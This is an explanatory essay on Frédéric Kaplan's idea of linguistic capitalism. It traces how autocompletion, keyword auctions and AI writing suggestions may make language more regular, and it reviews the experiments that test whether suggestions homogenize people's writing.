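# Frédéric Kaplan on autocompletion and the regularization of language

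## What did Kaplan claim about autocompletion, and how did he later revise it?

Frédéric Kaplan holds the chair of digital humanities at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The field uses computing to study history, literature and related subjects. His EPFL staff page, *Frédéric Kaplan*, also lists artificial intelligence, robotics and models of language acquisition and evolution among his fields. Since 2011 he has argued that software that helps people write could change the languages they write in.

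Kaplan began with autocompletion, software that suggests how to finish a word, query or sentence as a person types. On phones and in email it is often called predictive text. In its basic form, the software compares what the person has typed with a large store of earlier text and offers the few most likely continuations. Someone who types "cheap fl" into a search box might see "cheap flights" and accept it with one tap. Kaplan asked who supplies this feature, which most users see as just a convenience, and how that company earns its money.

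### From a newspaper article to linguistic capitalism

*Le Monde diplomatique*, a French monthly, published Kaplan's "Quand les mots valent de l'or" ("When words are worth gold") in November 2011. A February 2013 broadcast, archived as Avis d’expert‧e‧s' *Linguistic capitalism or when words are worth their weight in gold* (2013), used the same comparison. According to its caption, Google made 40 billion a year, or 110 million a day, from selling words.

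The scholarly version, *Linguistic Capitalism and Algorithmic Mediation*, appeared in the journal *Representations* in 2014. Kaplan starts from a newer figure, Google's 2012 revenue of 50 billion dollars, and explains it by two algorithms. Google became popular through an algorithm that ranked web pages by the links they received from other pages, with links from important pages counting for more, and it became rich through another that priced keywords. Its popularity also brought in data, since every query added to Google's record of what people write and how they write it. Kaplan calls this record linguistic capital and the business of turning it into money linguistic capitalism. Google first did this by auctioning keywords to advertisers.

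Kaplan thinks Google operates in what he calls an economy of expression, in which a company gains by having as many people as possible write through its products every day, so that it can model how language changes and mediate what they write. In his view, the common description of the web as an attention economy, in which companies compete for the user's gaze, misses this aim. He thinks scholars should study many of Google's free services in this light, and he cites Gmail and Google Docs as places where people now express themselves through a Google interface.

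Kaplan calls a tool that comes between what a person means to write and the finished text a "linguistic prosthesis". In 2014 he used the phrase for Google's autocompletion without defining it. A decade later, in *Linguistic Prostheses*, Kaplan (2024) defined it broadly as any tool, device or technology that transforms the writing process, including spelling correctors and chatbots. The medical metaphor leaves open whether the writer has gained or lost an ability, an ambiguity that became more important in his later work.

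### The argument of 2014, step by step

Kaplan's argument starts with Google's revenue, which comes from advertisers bidding on words. A string of letters that no advertiser wants therefore has no direct value to Google. Advertisers can in principle bid on anything that has a name, but Kaplan notes that in practice they bid on only some words. He and Anna Jobin, his co-author on a 2013 study of autocompletion, call the English words that advertisers bid on Google-ese. The French and German equivalents are Googlais and Googlisch.

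Kaplan argues that correcting a typing error both helps the user and turns worthless linguistic material into a possible source of income for Google. Advertisers rarely bid on misspelled words. If a user types "vacaton" and the software changes it to "vacation", one of Kaplan's examples of a very competitive keyword, the user gets the intended query and Google can sell advertising against it. This is the easiest of his claims about language to accept, because the correct spelling plainly attracts more advertisers.

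Kaplan's claim is broader when the software extends a sound phrase rather than correcting a faulty one. A likely continuation is, roughly, one that many people have written before, so users who accept it move their wording closer to common usage. This shift is regularization. Kaplan writes that Google's autocompletion "may not be explicitly biased toward more economically valuable expressions", but that it nevertheless tends to turn natural language into "more regular, economically exploitable linguistic subsets". On this account, prediction from past data would be enough to produce this effect, even if no engineer had favoured the lucrative phrases.

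That last quotation links regularity with commercial value, but language can have one without the other. "How are you" is very regular English, yet probably of little use to most advertisers, while the name of a rare disease might be uncommon but expensive to advertise on. The two properties could plausibly be connected, because a company can price and auction one string typed by a thousand users more easily than a thousand private variants of it. But Kaplan does not spell this reasoning out, and regular language may be only loosely related to saleable language. He and Jobin had called their own study of the matter preliminary.

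Kaplan writes that the more people use Google's linguistic prosthesis, the more likely the transformation is to happen. He gives no measurements, and his claim could mean two things. It might mean only that accepted suggestions make up a larger share of all text, which would almost automatically make text more regular if the suggestions are more regular than what people would have typed. Or it might mean that people pick up habits from the suggestions and keep them when they write by hand. This second claim is about learning and would need separate evidence.

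Software that transforms text often relies on statistical models of text on the internet, and by 2014 algorithms had helped produce some of that text. Kaplan distinguishes primary resources, produced entirely by human authors, from secondary resources, such as machine translations, in which algorithms played an important part. As the share of secondary resources grows, the models may absorb some of their vocabulary and turns of phrase. Autocompletion may then suggest these to people as statistically plausible.

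Autocompletion alone would pull people towards what other people commonly write. But machine-made text of the early 2010s was often peculiar, full of grammatical sentences "that no natural speaker would ever write", as Kaplan puts it. If enough of this text enters the models, suggestions will drift towards its patterns, which may be some distance from the human average. Kaplan's best-known prediction is therefore conditional. He writes that a general tendency towards more regular and less idiomatic language "might be a reasonable hypothesis" if one considers autocompletion in isolation, together with people's growing tendency to use it. His next sentence begins with "Unfortunately" and introduces the data altered by machine-made text.

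Under this hypothesis, Kaplan writes, natural languages "could progressively evolve" to include both the biases of algorithms and the economic constraints of the market in words. He asks whether this is a new stage of grammatization, a term the French historian of linguistics Sylvain Auroux used for the way societies equip their languages with tools such as grammars and dictionaries. He also asks whether to expect something like a pidgin, the makeshift speech of people who lack a common language, or a creole, the fuller language that can grow out of a pidgin once children learn it from birth. He answers neither question. He asks researchers to monitor the commodified lexicons, to study the new "algorithmic dialects" and design software that recognizes them, and to document creolization if it occurs. He concludes that something will probably happen to language, but "we are not yet sure what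 it will be".

Kaplan becomes less confident as he moves from Google's business model to how people speak. He states the business model without qualification, but writes that autocompletion "tends to" regularize language, that models "may" absorb machine-made phrases, and that languages "could" change.

### Stronger versions of the claim

Some later readers have repeated Kaplan's conclusion without the conditional reasoning that leads to it. In *Natural Language as a Technological Tool* (2021), Aurora argues that contemporary capitalism, run by calculation, "implies a radical reduction" of what natural languages can do in meaning, syntax and word formation. To support this, Aurora writes "As a matter of fact" and continues with Kaplan's sentence about languages that "could" evolve, adding the word "even" and omitting the clause "If we follow this hypothesis". This presents Kaplan's conditional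 guess about change as factual evidence for a thesis about loss. Aurora goes on to warn of a possible "entropic death" of language, but Kaplan's text contains nothing so final, since a creole is a new language.

In fairness to Aurora, Kaplan also left out the "if" when he repeated the sentence about evolving languages in his abstract. He kept the "could", but someone who read only the abstract would think his thesis was bolder than it is in the body of the article.

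Aarthi Vadde, a literary scholar at Duke University, stretches Kaplan's claim in a different way. In *Inside and outside the Language Machines* (2024), she quotes the passage with all its hedges, but presents Kaplan as having suggested that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may coin words and expressions of their own. Kaplan did not mention such models in 2014; he was writing about spam, machine translation and the like. Vadde's extension is natural, since large language models are also statistical models of text. She is also calmer about the prospect than Aurora. She writes that an evolution of language driven by these models might sound nightmarish, but that internet slang has changed natural languages before, and she cites "rizz" and "goblin mode", two recent Oxford words of the year.

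The most careful early summary is a German review from the year of publication. Kaden (2014), in *Konzepte für den Gegenwartsdiskurs*, reproduces the passage on explicit bias in full. He adds that a company in Google's position could in principle steer people's language deliberately, though Kaplan's mechanism does not depend on deliberate steering. He also notes, as Kaplan does not, that Google can use Gmail and user profiles to connect ways of writing with identifiable people and their social networks.

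Kaden's main objection is that autocompletion and a possible creolization of language may be far from the most urgent effects of Google's near-monopoly, and that the idea of linguistic capitalism neglects how far digital coding now reaches into the rest of life. This objection doesn't refute Kaplan's argument, because it concerns which effects deserve study first. But it does count against treating a theory of keywords and suggestions as a general theory of digital capitalism.

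### The second regime

Kaplan later extended the argument to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. He sees them as the return on the linguistic capital he had described earlier. In his account, a handful of global companies had mediated the world's flows of language, which made it possible to build models with unprecedented performance. This history fits Google better than OpenAI, which had neither a search engine nor an email service when it released ChatGPT in 2022 and had trained its earlier models largely on text from the public web. Still, his economic observation that language people have already written has become the raw material for a product holds for both companies.

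Kaplan calls the new situation a "second regime of linguistic capitalism", in which the auction of words continues but companies now also sell linguistic services that replace writing itself. He compares these services to machine translation within a single language. A customer might put in a blunt note to his landlord and get back a courteous letter. The services help people express themselves more effectively and adapt their prose to a professional or private occasion.

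The reason for accepting the machine's words has also changed. In 2014 a suggestion saved the user some time, and readers could often recognize text written entirely by an algorithm because it was odd. Kaplan's newer premise is that algorithms produce writing with greater *performativité* than everyday language, by which he seems to mean that it is better at getting something done, so people will naturally use it. This weakens the old link between prosthesis and regular wording, because a customer who pays for a persuasive letter wants it to be effective, and the most common phrase may not be the most effective one.

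In his 2024 article, published in French in the journal *Intellectica*, Kaplan sorts linguistic prostheses into nine families: autocompletion, correction, transformation, instructions, conversation, composition, programming, assistants and representatives. He had discussed the first two ten years earlier. Conversation refers to chatbots. Representatives are presumably programs that write on a person's behalf, which makes it hard to say who the author is. Kaplan considers two consequences of these tools, their effect on authorship and the possible "proletarianization" of linguistic skills. He examines the second together with the business models now forming around the tools.

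The term comes from the Marxist tradition, where it describes people who lose their independent livelihood and have to sell their labour. Later writers, notably the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, extended it to the loss of know-how when a machine takes over a skill. Applied to writing, it would describe someone who once wrote their own letters and now relies on a company for that ability.

Kaplan puts the same worry in bodily terms when he discusses the second regime. He suggests that general use of linguistic prostheses could atrophy people's capacity for expression, first in writing and perhaps eventually in speech. He hedges this claim, as he did in 2014, but his concern has shifted from the wording people produce with the tool to their ability to express themselves without it.

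Neither effect implies the other. Someone may write in increasingly common phrases but still be able to write without suggestions, while a person who sends varied, elegant letters written by a model may lose the ability to write one. The two claims also require different tests. Researchers can check for regularization by comparing texts that people wrote with and without suggestions. To check for atrophy, they have to take the tool away, preferably after months or years of use, and see how well people still write.

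## Does autocompletion steer people towards words that advertisers buy?

For autocompletion to favour the words that advertisers buy, some words must earn Google more than others. Kaplan attributes the differences in earnings to an auction that Google held for every search, about three billion times a day in 2012.

### The keyword auction

An advertiser chooses a keyword, such as "vacation", and names the most it will pay each time someone clicks on its ad. Google gives the ad a quality score from 1 to 10. The score depends on how well the ad's text fits the keyword, how often people click on the ad and how good the linked website is, among other things, but Google keeps the exact formula secret. It multiplies each bid by the ad's score and ranks the ads by the result. This is a second-price auction, so the winner usually pays less than its bid, roughly the lowest amount that would still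 have kept it ahead of the next advertiser.

Suppose two travel agencies, A and B, want to appear beside searches for "vacation". A bids 2.00 dollars and has a quality score of 4, which gives it a rank of 8. B bids 1.20 dollars and has a score of 8, so its rank is 9.6 and its ad comes first. B pays about 1.00 dollar (8 divided by 8), just enough to keep its rank above A's. Google puts B first although A bid more, because Google earns nothing from an ad that people ignore, and B's higher score suggests that more people will click its ad.

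Google now also considers the searcher's location and device, the time, the nature of the search terms and the other results on the page, according to *Ad Rank*, a Google help page for advertisers. Ads must also clear minimum thresholds, which can vary with the subject. Google's *Ad Rank thresholds* gives weddings and basket-weaving classes as examples of subjects whose thresholds might differ. These thresholds affect what advertisers pay, so rival bids alone don't set the price of a word. In August 2024 a US court found that Google had charged "supracompetitive prices" (above the competitive level) for text ads. The US Department of Justice's slides from the case, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the finding.

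### What a misspelling is worth

In his example of the corrected typing error, Kaplan assumes that a misspelled query earns Google very little. This was partly true until May 2012, because advertisers who chose the stricter kinds of keyword matching, exact and phrase match, reached only people who typed the keyword as written. Their ads for "waterproof sunblock" did not appear when someone searched for "waterpoof sunblock".

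Some advertisers got round this by bidding on the errors themselves. In Google's *New matching behavior for phrase and exact match keywords* (2012), a marketing manager at GameDuell recalls how much time her team had spent entering hundreds of misspelled brand names. In 2013, Anna Jobin and Kaplan included misspelled words in Google-ese, along with acronyms, place names and foreign expressions. Misspellings therefore earned Google some money, though not much.

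From mid-May 2012 Google matched exact and phrase keywords to misspellings, plurals and other close variants by default. It reported that at least 7% of searches contained a misspelling, and that in early experiments the change brought 3% more ad clicks to advertisers who used these types of matching. The 3% includes all the variants, so misspellings alone must account for less. Google (2014) announced in August 2014 that it would remove the option to refuse such matches, an option most advertisers had never used. By that summer, when Kaplan's article came out, Google could already sell most advertisers a click from someone who had typed "vacaton" without correcting the spelling.

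Matching has since become much looser. Google's *Keyword close variants* now covers synonyms, paraphrases and searches with the same intent. An advertiser that bids on "bathing suits" may reach someone who types "swimming suits", and a bid on "images royalty free" may match "free copyright images". Google thus does much of the regularizing after the user has typed, by matching many wordings to one keyword. This greatly weakens the commercial reason for steering people towards particular wordings.

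There is still a commercial reason to change what people search for. Someone who types "rome" might want a hotel or the dates of an emperor, and a hotel chain would not want to advertise on the second search, even if it were spelled correctly. If autocompletion does steer people towards words that advertisers buy, the effect should be easiest to find in cases like this, where the suggestions differ in meaning. A corrected typo is poor evidence of steering because it helps both the user and the advertiser.

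In its 2024 ruling, the court counted the loss of the option to refuse keyword matching as one way Google's product had become worse for advertisers. This lends some support to Kaden, who doubted that autocompletion was the most urgent effect of Google's power, because the harm the court described was to advertisers' prices and choices. But a competition case would not normally examine users' wording, so the ruling doesn't show whether that had changed too.

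### The study that Jobin and Kaplan planned

At a digital humanities conference in Nebraska in July 2013, Jobin and Kaplan proposed a way for people outside Google to test for this steering. They defined two functions. A(x) returns the set of suggestions {s} that Google offers when someone types the string x into the search box, and V(s) returns the bid that Google recommends to advertisers for a suggestion s. They wanted to measure whether V(s) influences which suggestions A(x) returns.

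For the string "rome", A might return "rome weather", "rome hotels" and "rome history". V would probably be highest for "rome hotels". If Google considered price, "rome hotels" should appear more often than its popularity would explain. Both functions can change from day to day, so Jobin and Kaplan planned to measure them repeatedly.

No one can check every possible string every day, so Jobin and Kaplan borrowed an algorithm from Kaplan's earlier work with Pierre-Yves Oudeyer on machines that learn in an open-ended way. It selects more queries from areas where its predictions are improving fastest, instead of picking them at random. In this study, those areas would typically be groups of queries whose recommended bids were changing. Each day a script would choose a set of queries, collect Google's suggestions and look up the bid for each suggestion. Jobin and Kaplan intended to do this for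 a year in English and then publish their models for other researchers.

They wrote that the preliminary study would let them make only "first educated guesses" about whether Google's market in words affects natural languages. They do not appear to have published the results. Kaplan cites the study in his 2014 article but reports no measurements from it and leaves the question open.

Even a strong correlation between suggestions and bids would have been hard to interpret. Many people look for hotels in Rome, which makes "rome hotels" a likely suggestion, and hotels advertise on that search for the same reason. Popularity could therefore produce the correlation even if no engineer at Google had considered the price. A better test would compare suggestions that are about equally popular but differ in price. The study also sampled queries with changing bids, which may not be typical of what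 people search for. Jobin and Kaplan expected a good model only for "certain subspaces" of the language.

### What is known about Google's suggestions

Google lists the main factors behind its suggestions on a help page. Its systems look for common queries that match what the person has typed, and consider language, location, current trends and past searches. They may also predict single words and phrases from patterns found across the web. Google filters out some suggestions, such as violent or hateful ones. The page doesn't mention bids or advertising revenue.

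In a 2020 post, Google said that it does not just show the most common predictions overall. Two people in different cities may see different suggestions, which complicates Kaplan's view that the tool pulls everyone towards the statistical average. An outsider who found an unpopular but lucrative suggestion at the top of the list therefore could not immediately blame advertising. Google does not mention bids, but this is only weak evidence that it ignores them, since it would have little reason to disclose using them.

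An exhibit from the US antitrust case against Google (US Department of Justice, 2023) contains executives' emails from 2019 about Chrome's address bar, where people can type searches as well as web addresses. Anil Sabharwal, a Chrome executive, hoped that "search ranking improvements" there would materially increase the number of searches. Jerry Dischler, who worked on ads, asked for links to the experiments so that his team could determine their effect on revenue. Search Engine Journal reports that Sabharwal also asked how much harm to users' experience his colleagues would accept.

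Google's search executive Ben Gomes was uneasy too, and wrote in 2019 that his team was "getting too close to the money", according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). A Google spokesperson replied that the company's ads do not affect its unpaid search results, but that reply does not cover suggestions. The emails show that Google considered revenue when making decisions about a search box, which makes Kaplan's suspicion more reasonable. But the executives were discussing how to get more searches, which is a different aim from getting people to use more expensive words.

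### Common words and expensive words

Pip Thornton, a geographer now at the University of Edinburgh, took up Kaplan's economic claim by pricing poems. In *Language in the Age of Algorithmic Reproduction*, Thornton (2019) describes entering the words of a poem into Google's keyword planner, which recommends bids to advertisers. She then put the words back in order and printed them with their prices on a shop receipt. The first poem she priced, William Stafford's "At the Bomb Testing Site", came to £45.88 on the afternoon of 7 May 2016. A mathematician colleague, Ben Curtis, helped her automate the process, and she called the resulting artwork {poem}.py.

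On 19 May 2016, the words in the opening line of Wordsworth's poem about daffodils cost advertisers £4.19. "Cloud" cost £2.12, "lonely" £0.91 and "a" £0.46, while "wandered" cost nothing. "Cloud" is expensive because companies sell cloud computing. Similarly, *{poem}.py* (Thornton, 2016) attributes the prices of "crowd" and "host", which appear later in the poem, to crowdfunding and web hosting.

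The receipt is also evidence against a simple link between how common a word is and how much it costs. "A" is one of the most common words in English, yet "cloud" cost more than four times as much. Thornton discusses a more extreme case, "mesothelioma", a cancer caused by asbestos. Few people search for it, but the recommended bid is very high because lawsuits over the disease are lucrative. She treats the word as an exception to a general rule that popular words are worth more. Kaden's description seems more accurate. He expected high prices for strings that are either very popular or very clear in purpose, such as the German for "buy cars".

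A rare phrase can also earn Google more than a common one. If people searched for a common phrase 10,000 times and clicked on an ad in 2% of cases, at 10 cents a click, Google would earn 20 dollars. If they searched for a rare legal term only 100 times but clicked in 5% of cases, at 40 dollars a click, it would earn 200 dollars. A company that wanted to steer people towards the most profitable searches would therefore sometimes have to steer them away from common phrases.

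Thornton's prices are recommended bids for single words, not sums that anyone paid, and they vary with the date and the country. They also don't show whether Google changes what people write. The keyword planner gave her a rough indication of how often people searched for each word, so researchers could have used it to add the control that Jobin and Kaplan's design needed, a comparison of equally popular suggestions with different prices.

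Her thesis does describe one case in which Google changed her wording. In February 2014 she searched for "wives and girlfriends sexist", and Google replaced the last word with "sexiest" without asking first, as she recalls in the University of Edinburgh's *What are our words worth in the digital age?*. Google left "sexist" unchanged when she searched for it with the name of David Cameron, the British prime minister, but changed it to "sexiest" for the footballer David Beckham. Thornton had made no spelling mistake, so the correction replaced a search about prejudice with one about looks.

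She explains the substitution mainly by statistics, since "sexiest" was more likely to occur near "wives and girlfriends" in the text that Google had processed. She thinks advertising may have strengthened the association, but her searches can't separate the two effects. The difference between Cameron and Beckham is consistent with the statistical explanation, since people presumably write "sexiest" more often about a footballer. The example therefore illustrates regularization going wrong much better than it illustrates commercial steering.

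Thornton also argues that the market affects which meaning of a word Google returns. Someone who types "cloud" gets cloud computing, and she says in the interview that "you literally cannot search for the Wordsworth cloud". This is too strong, as adding "daffodils" to the query should find the poem. But Kaplan's argument about wording doesn't cover the effect she describes, in which the user's word stays the same and results for its commercial sense displace those for its poetic one. Even here, popularity could explain the results instead, if most people who search for "cloud" want the computing kind.

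### From the search box to email

*In Other Words* (Chokshi, 2021) extends the argument to Smart Compose, which Gmail introduced in 2018. It suggests the next words of an email, which the writer can accept by pressing tab. Chokshi cites Google's engineers, who wrote that the model memorizes only common phrases that multiple users have used. Following Kaplan and Thornton, she adds that common phrases are lucrative, and concludes that Smart Compose directs people's expression into language with economic value.

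Thornton's prices show that the second premise is the weak one. A rule that the model should memorize only widely shared phrases also has a use apart from making money, because it reduces the chance that one person's private message will be suggested to someone else.

Chokshi's claim about data is more plausible. To announce how many characters Smart Compose had saved, Google had to record which suggestions people accepted. She thinks this record could help it forecast advertising revenue and show advertisers which keywords are common. In a note she concedes that her discussion, pieced together from Google's public statements, is "not entirely free of speculation". She also reports that in 2017, the year before Smart Compose appeared, Google said it would stop reading individual emails to personalize ads. It kept scanning them for other purposes, including to improve the suggestions, and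 advertisers could still bid on keywords for ads in Gmail. None of this shows that Google used accepted suggestions to sell ads.

Her arithmetic suggests that the early effect on wording was small. Google announced that Smart Compose was saving two billion characters a week, or less than two for each of Gmail's 1.5 billion users. Some people used the feature heavily and many may not have used it at all, but at that rate it was supplying only a tiny part of what people wrote in Gmail.

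### Advertising in AI assistants

The motive that Kaplan described has applied to chatbots since early 2026, when OpenAI began to show ads in ChatGPT. By 31 August the ads were earning 1 billion dollars a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), or about a fiftieth of Google's revenue in 2012. By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI already sold writing services, and it now also earns money in the older way, by selling advertisers access to people while they express what they want.

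ChatGPT still auctions ads, but the advertiser's keyword matters less. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that works out what someone wants over several turns of a conversation before it runs the auction. To find possible ads, the system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model also uses the chat to select candidate ads.

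Such a system has little need for regular wording. If a parent writes three rambling sentences about rain, tired children and a week off in March, the software can recognize a wish for a holiday and match it to a travel ad, even though the word "vacation" never appears. Kaplan's economic reason for regularizing people's language is therefore weaker in a chatbot than it was in the search box of 2012. But the company has more reason to want people to express themselves through its product, because a long conversation gives much more information about what they might buy. Kaplan's idea of an economy of expression therefore applies better to chatbots than his example of the misspelled keyword does.

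OpenAI selects ads separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's replies, so the winner of an ad auction doesn't choose the words of the reply. EconoTimes presents this separation partly as a matter of reliability, since a fault in the advertising service then doesn't delay the answer. But OpenAI has begun to test a format that gives advertisers a larger part in the conversation. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, chatbots paid for by a business that people can talk to after they click on an ad.

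Google's new search box is closer to the autocompletion that Kaplan wrote about. In May 2026 the company introduced suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete" and help people formulate their questions (*A new era for AI Search*). Such a suggestion can supply a whole request, including a purpose the user had not yet put into words. Google did not say whether advertising revenue affects which suggestions it shows. To find out, researchers could adapt Jobin and Kaplan's test and check whether questions about buying something are suggested more often than other equally popular questions about the same subject.

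## Do text suggestions make people's writing more alike?

Researchers can test whether autocompletion makes language more regular without knowing anything about Google's revenue. But "more regular" can mean at least four things, and suggestions may make writing more regular in one sense but less regular in another.

### Four meanings of "more regular"

Suggestions may lead people to use fewer words that the software did not predict. One experimental keyboard would have offered five of the eight words in the caption "a train pulling into a quaint train station" before the writer began typing them. It would have offered only seven of the sixteen words in another caption for the same photograph, one that included the phrase "a baby blue building".

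Suggestions may also narrow the vocabulary within a text. A common measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8.

Third, different people may write more alike, which researchers measure by comparing pairs of texts on the same topic. Finally, any of these changes may last after people stop using the software.

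Suppose everyone who describes a favourite dish accepts the suggestion "aromatic". Each description may gain a word its writer would not have used, which makes its vocabulary more varied, but the descriptions become more alike. Conversely, a keyboard that adapts to one woman's habits could make her messages more predictable without making them more like other people's.

Kaplan's argument requires writers to become more alike, because he is concerned with whole languages, and a language becomes more regular when its users produce a narrower range of wordings. In his account, this would happen through more predictable writing. The argument doesn't require each text to have a smaller vocabulary. Only its stronger version, in which people pick up habits from the suggestions, requires a lasting change in how they write. His concern about altered data holds even if habits don't change, because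 a model learns from the finished text.

### Captions on a predictive keyboard

In most early experiments on phone keyboards, people copied set phrases while researchers measured their speed, so suggestions could not change the wording. For *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people in the US and Canada use their own touchscreen devices to write captions for photographs. Each person wrote twelve captions. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of them, showed none for another four, and showed suggestions for the remaining four only when the software's confidence was fairly high. The software was trained on captions of other photographs and had no access to the pictures being captioned.

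With suggestions always visible, the average caption contained 5.6 words that the software would not have predicted, compared with 6.7 without suggestions (a difference of 1.1 words, 95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). The share of predictable words rose from 55% to 61%, mainly because people left words out. Captions were about 0.8 words shorter with suggestions, while the number of predictable words rose so little that chance could explain the increase.

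Arnold and colleagues think the suggestions sometimes led people to skip a word. For example, someone about to write "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and tap it, leaving out "green". In other cases, people may have replaced a precise word with a more likely one, such as "hitter" with "man". In an exploratory analysis, people used about three fewer adjectives per ten captions when suggestions were always visible, which fits this explanation.

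Suggestions also reduced typing errors. Of the 124 captions with typos, 73 were written without suggestions, although only a third of all captions were written that way. Kaplan treated correcting errors and extending phrases that were already correct as parts of one process, but the two can be separated here because the researchers corrected the typos before counting predictable words. Better spelling therefore does not explain the main result.

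The experiment supports the first step of Kaplan's argument, but it didn't measure whether different people's captions became more alike. Unlike an ordinary phone keyboard, the one in the experiment was also trained on the kind of text people were writing. The researchers warned against assuming that commercial products have an effect of the same size.

Longer suggestions probably have more influence. For *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (2016), Arnold, Gajos and Kalai had students write restaurant reviews with a keyboard that showed either the next word or the same word followed by a preview of up to five more. In the reviews they analysed, the software had offered 63% of the words when it previewed phrases and 51% when it showed single words. Everyone saw suggestions, so the study didn't measure how far either version moved people from their unaided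 wording. But it suggests that results for single words may understate the effect of Smart Compose, which offers phrases.

### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared writers with one another. They paid 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write four short texts in English, each at least 50 words long. The topics were a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. While writing, 65 of the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in grey beside the cursor, and could accept them by pressing tab. The other 53 wrote without help. Among participants who had suggestions, the accepted text made up about 53% of what the Indian group wrote and 42% of what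 the American group wrote.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how alike the texts were by turning each one into an embedding and calculating the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random pair written with suggestions would be more alike than a random pair written without them about 62% of the time. Texts by writers from the same country also became more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the US.

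Suggestions shifted Indians' writing toward that of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, but shifted Americans' writing toward that of unaided Indians by only 0.12. Indians accepted more of the suggestions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result complicates Kaplan's idea of regular language, because a model's default wording may be normal in one country and foreign in another.

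Some of the convergence was in what people wrote about. The software's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. None of the Indians writing without suggestions chose sushi, but it appeared in three essays by Indians who had them. Descriptions of Diwali written without suggestions included details such as the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those written with them tended towards family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Two essays about sushi will have similar embeddings even if they are written very differently, so the similarity scores reflect subject as well as wording.

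The emails are better evidence about wording, because people didn't have to name a dish or a festival in them. A statistical classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% when they had them, where guessing would be right about half the time. A suggestion could still have supplied a writer's reason for taking leave, but the most common suggestions for this task were stock phrases such as "finds you well".

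With suggestions, Indian writers used more varied words even as their writing became more like everyone else's. The type-token ratio of their texts rose to match that of the American texts, which hardly changed. Researchers who measured only vocabulary would have missed the convergence, or even taken the result as evidence against Kaplan.

The evidence is less certain than the study's very small p-values make it seem. Its test of similarity across the two countries treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the texts and each text belonged to many pairs. Treating the pairs as independent doesn't change the average difference, but it overstates the certainty that the difference would appear in another sample.

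How much people rely on suggestions also depends on what they believe about the software. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the design, giving suggestions to all 149 Indian and American participants. Those who first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as religion and trust relied on the AI about 20% less on average than those who saw no chart. Their texts also contained more unique wording, though not if the chart compared the AI's values with their own. Because no one wrote without suggestions, the experiment cannot show how much variety the suggestions had removed.

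### Is prediction enough?

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came close to testing Kaplan's idea that prediction alone is enough to regularize language. They compared GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback.

The 38 participants were native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting. They wrote 300 argumentative essays on questions such as what students should learn at school, a third of them without a model and a third with each model. Suggestions appeared only when a writer pressed tab, which brought up five possible continuations. Writers had to do this at least five times per essay but could reject every suggestion. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

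Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to its main points and measured how much these overlapped with those of the other essays on the same topic. The average score was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant, but the one with GPT-3 was not. InstructGPT also raised the share of five-word sequences that repeated an earlier one across all the essays, from 0.9% to 2.3%.

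The null result for GPT-3 is a problem for Kaplan's argument, since GPT-3 was the closer of the two models to the software he described. But ordinary autocompletion shows the most likely continuations, whereas the researchers made both models choose partly at random to keep the suggestions varied. This would have weakened the push towards common wording that Kaplan had in mind. The study may also have been too small to detect a slight effect.

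The phrases people typed themselves were no more repetitive with either model than when they wrote alone. The convergence came from the text they accepted, so its size should depend on how much they accept. GPT-4o supplied around half of each text in the experiment with Indian and American participants, while Smart Compose at first supplied very little of what people wrote in Gmail. Even if both tools make writing more alike, the size of the effect would differ greatly.

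Suggestions can still influence people who don't accept them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media's effect on society. The researchers set up an inline assistant to argue for one side and offer continuations when the writer paused. Topics in its suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers accounted for the wording people had accepted. In interviews with 19 other participants, the researchers found that writers had often read a suggestion before working out their own next idea, yet felt fully in control. Some of the association between suggested and written topics may reflect the writers' influence on the suggestions, because the assistant based them on what people had already typed. The finding also concerns topics, which two people can raise in quite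 different words.

All these experiments used short tasks in English, and nearly all the participants were writing for pay. Someone who wants to finish a paid task may accept a phrase that they would reject in a letter to a friend. On the other hand, a few minutes with an unfamiliar tool cannot reproduce years of daily use. The strongest evidence that suggestions make writing more alike comes from models that write far more fluently than the software of 2014. None of the experiments involved a search box, where Kaplan's argument began.

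### After the software is gone

In the caption and essay experiments, the same people wrote both with and without suggestions, in varying order. If they had carried habits from the suggestions into their unaided texts, the two sets would have looked more alike and the measured effect would have been too small. But such a session can at most reveal habits that last for minutes or hours.

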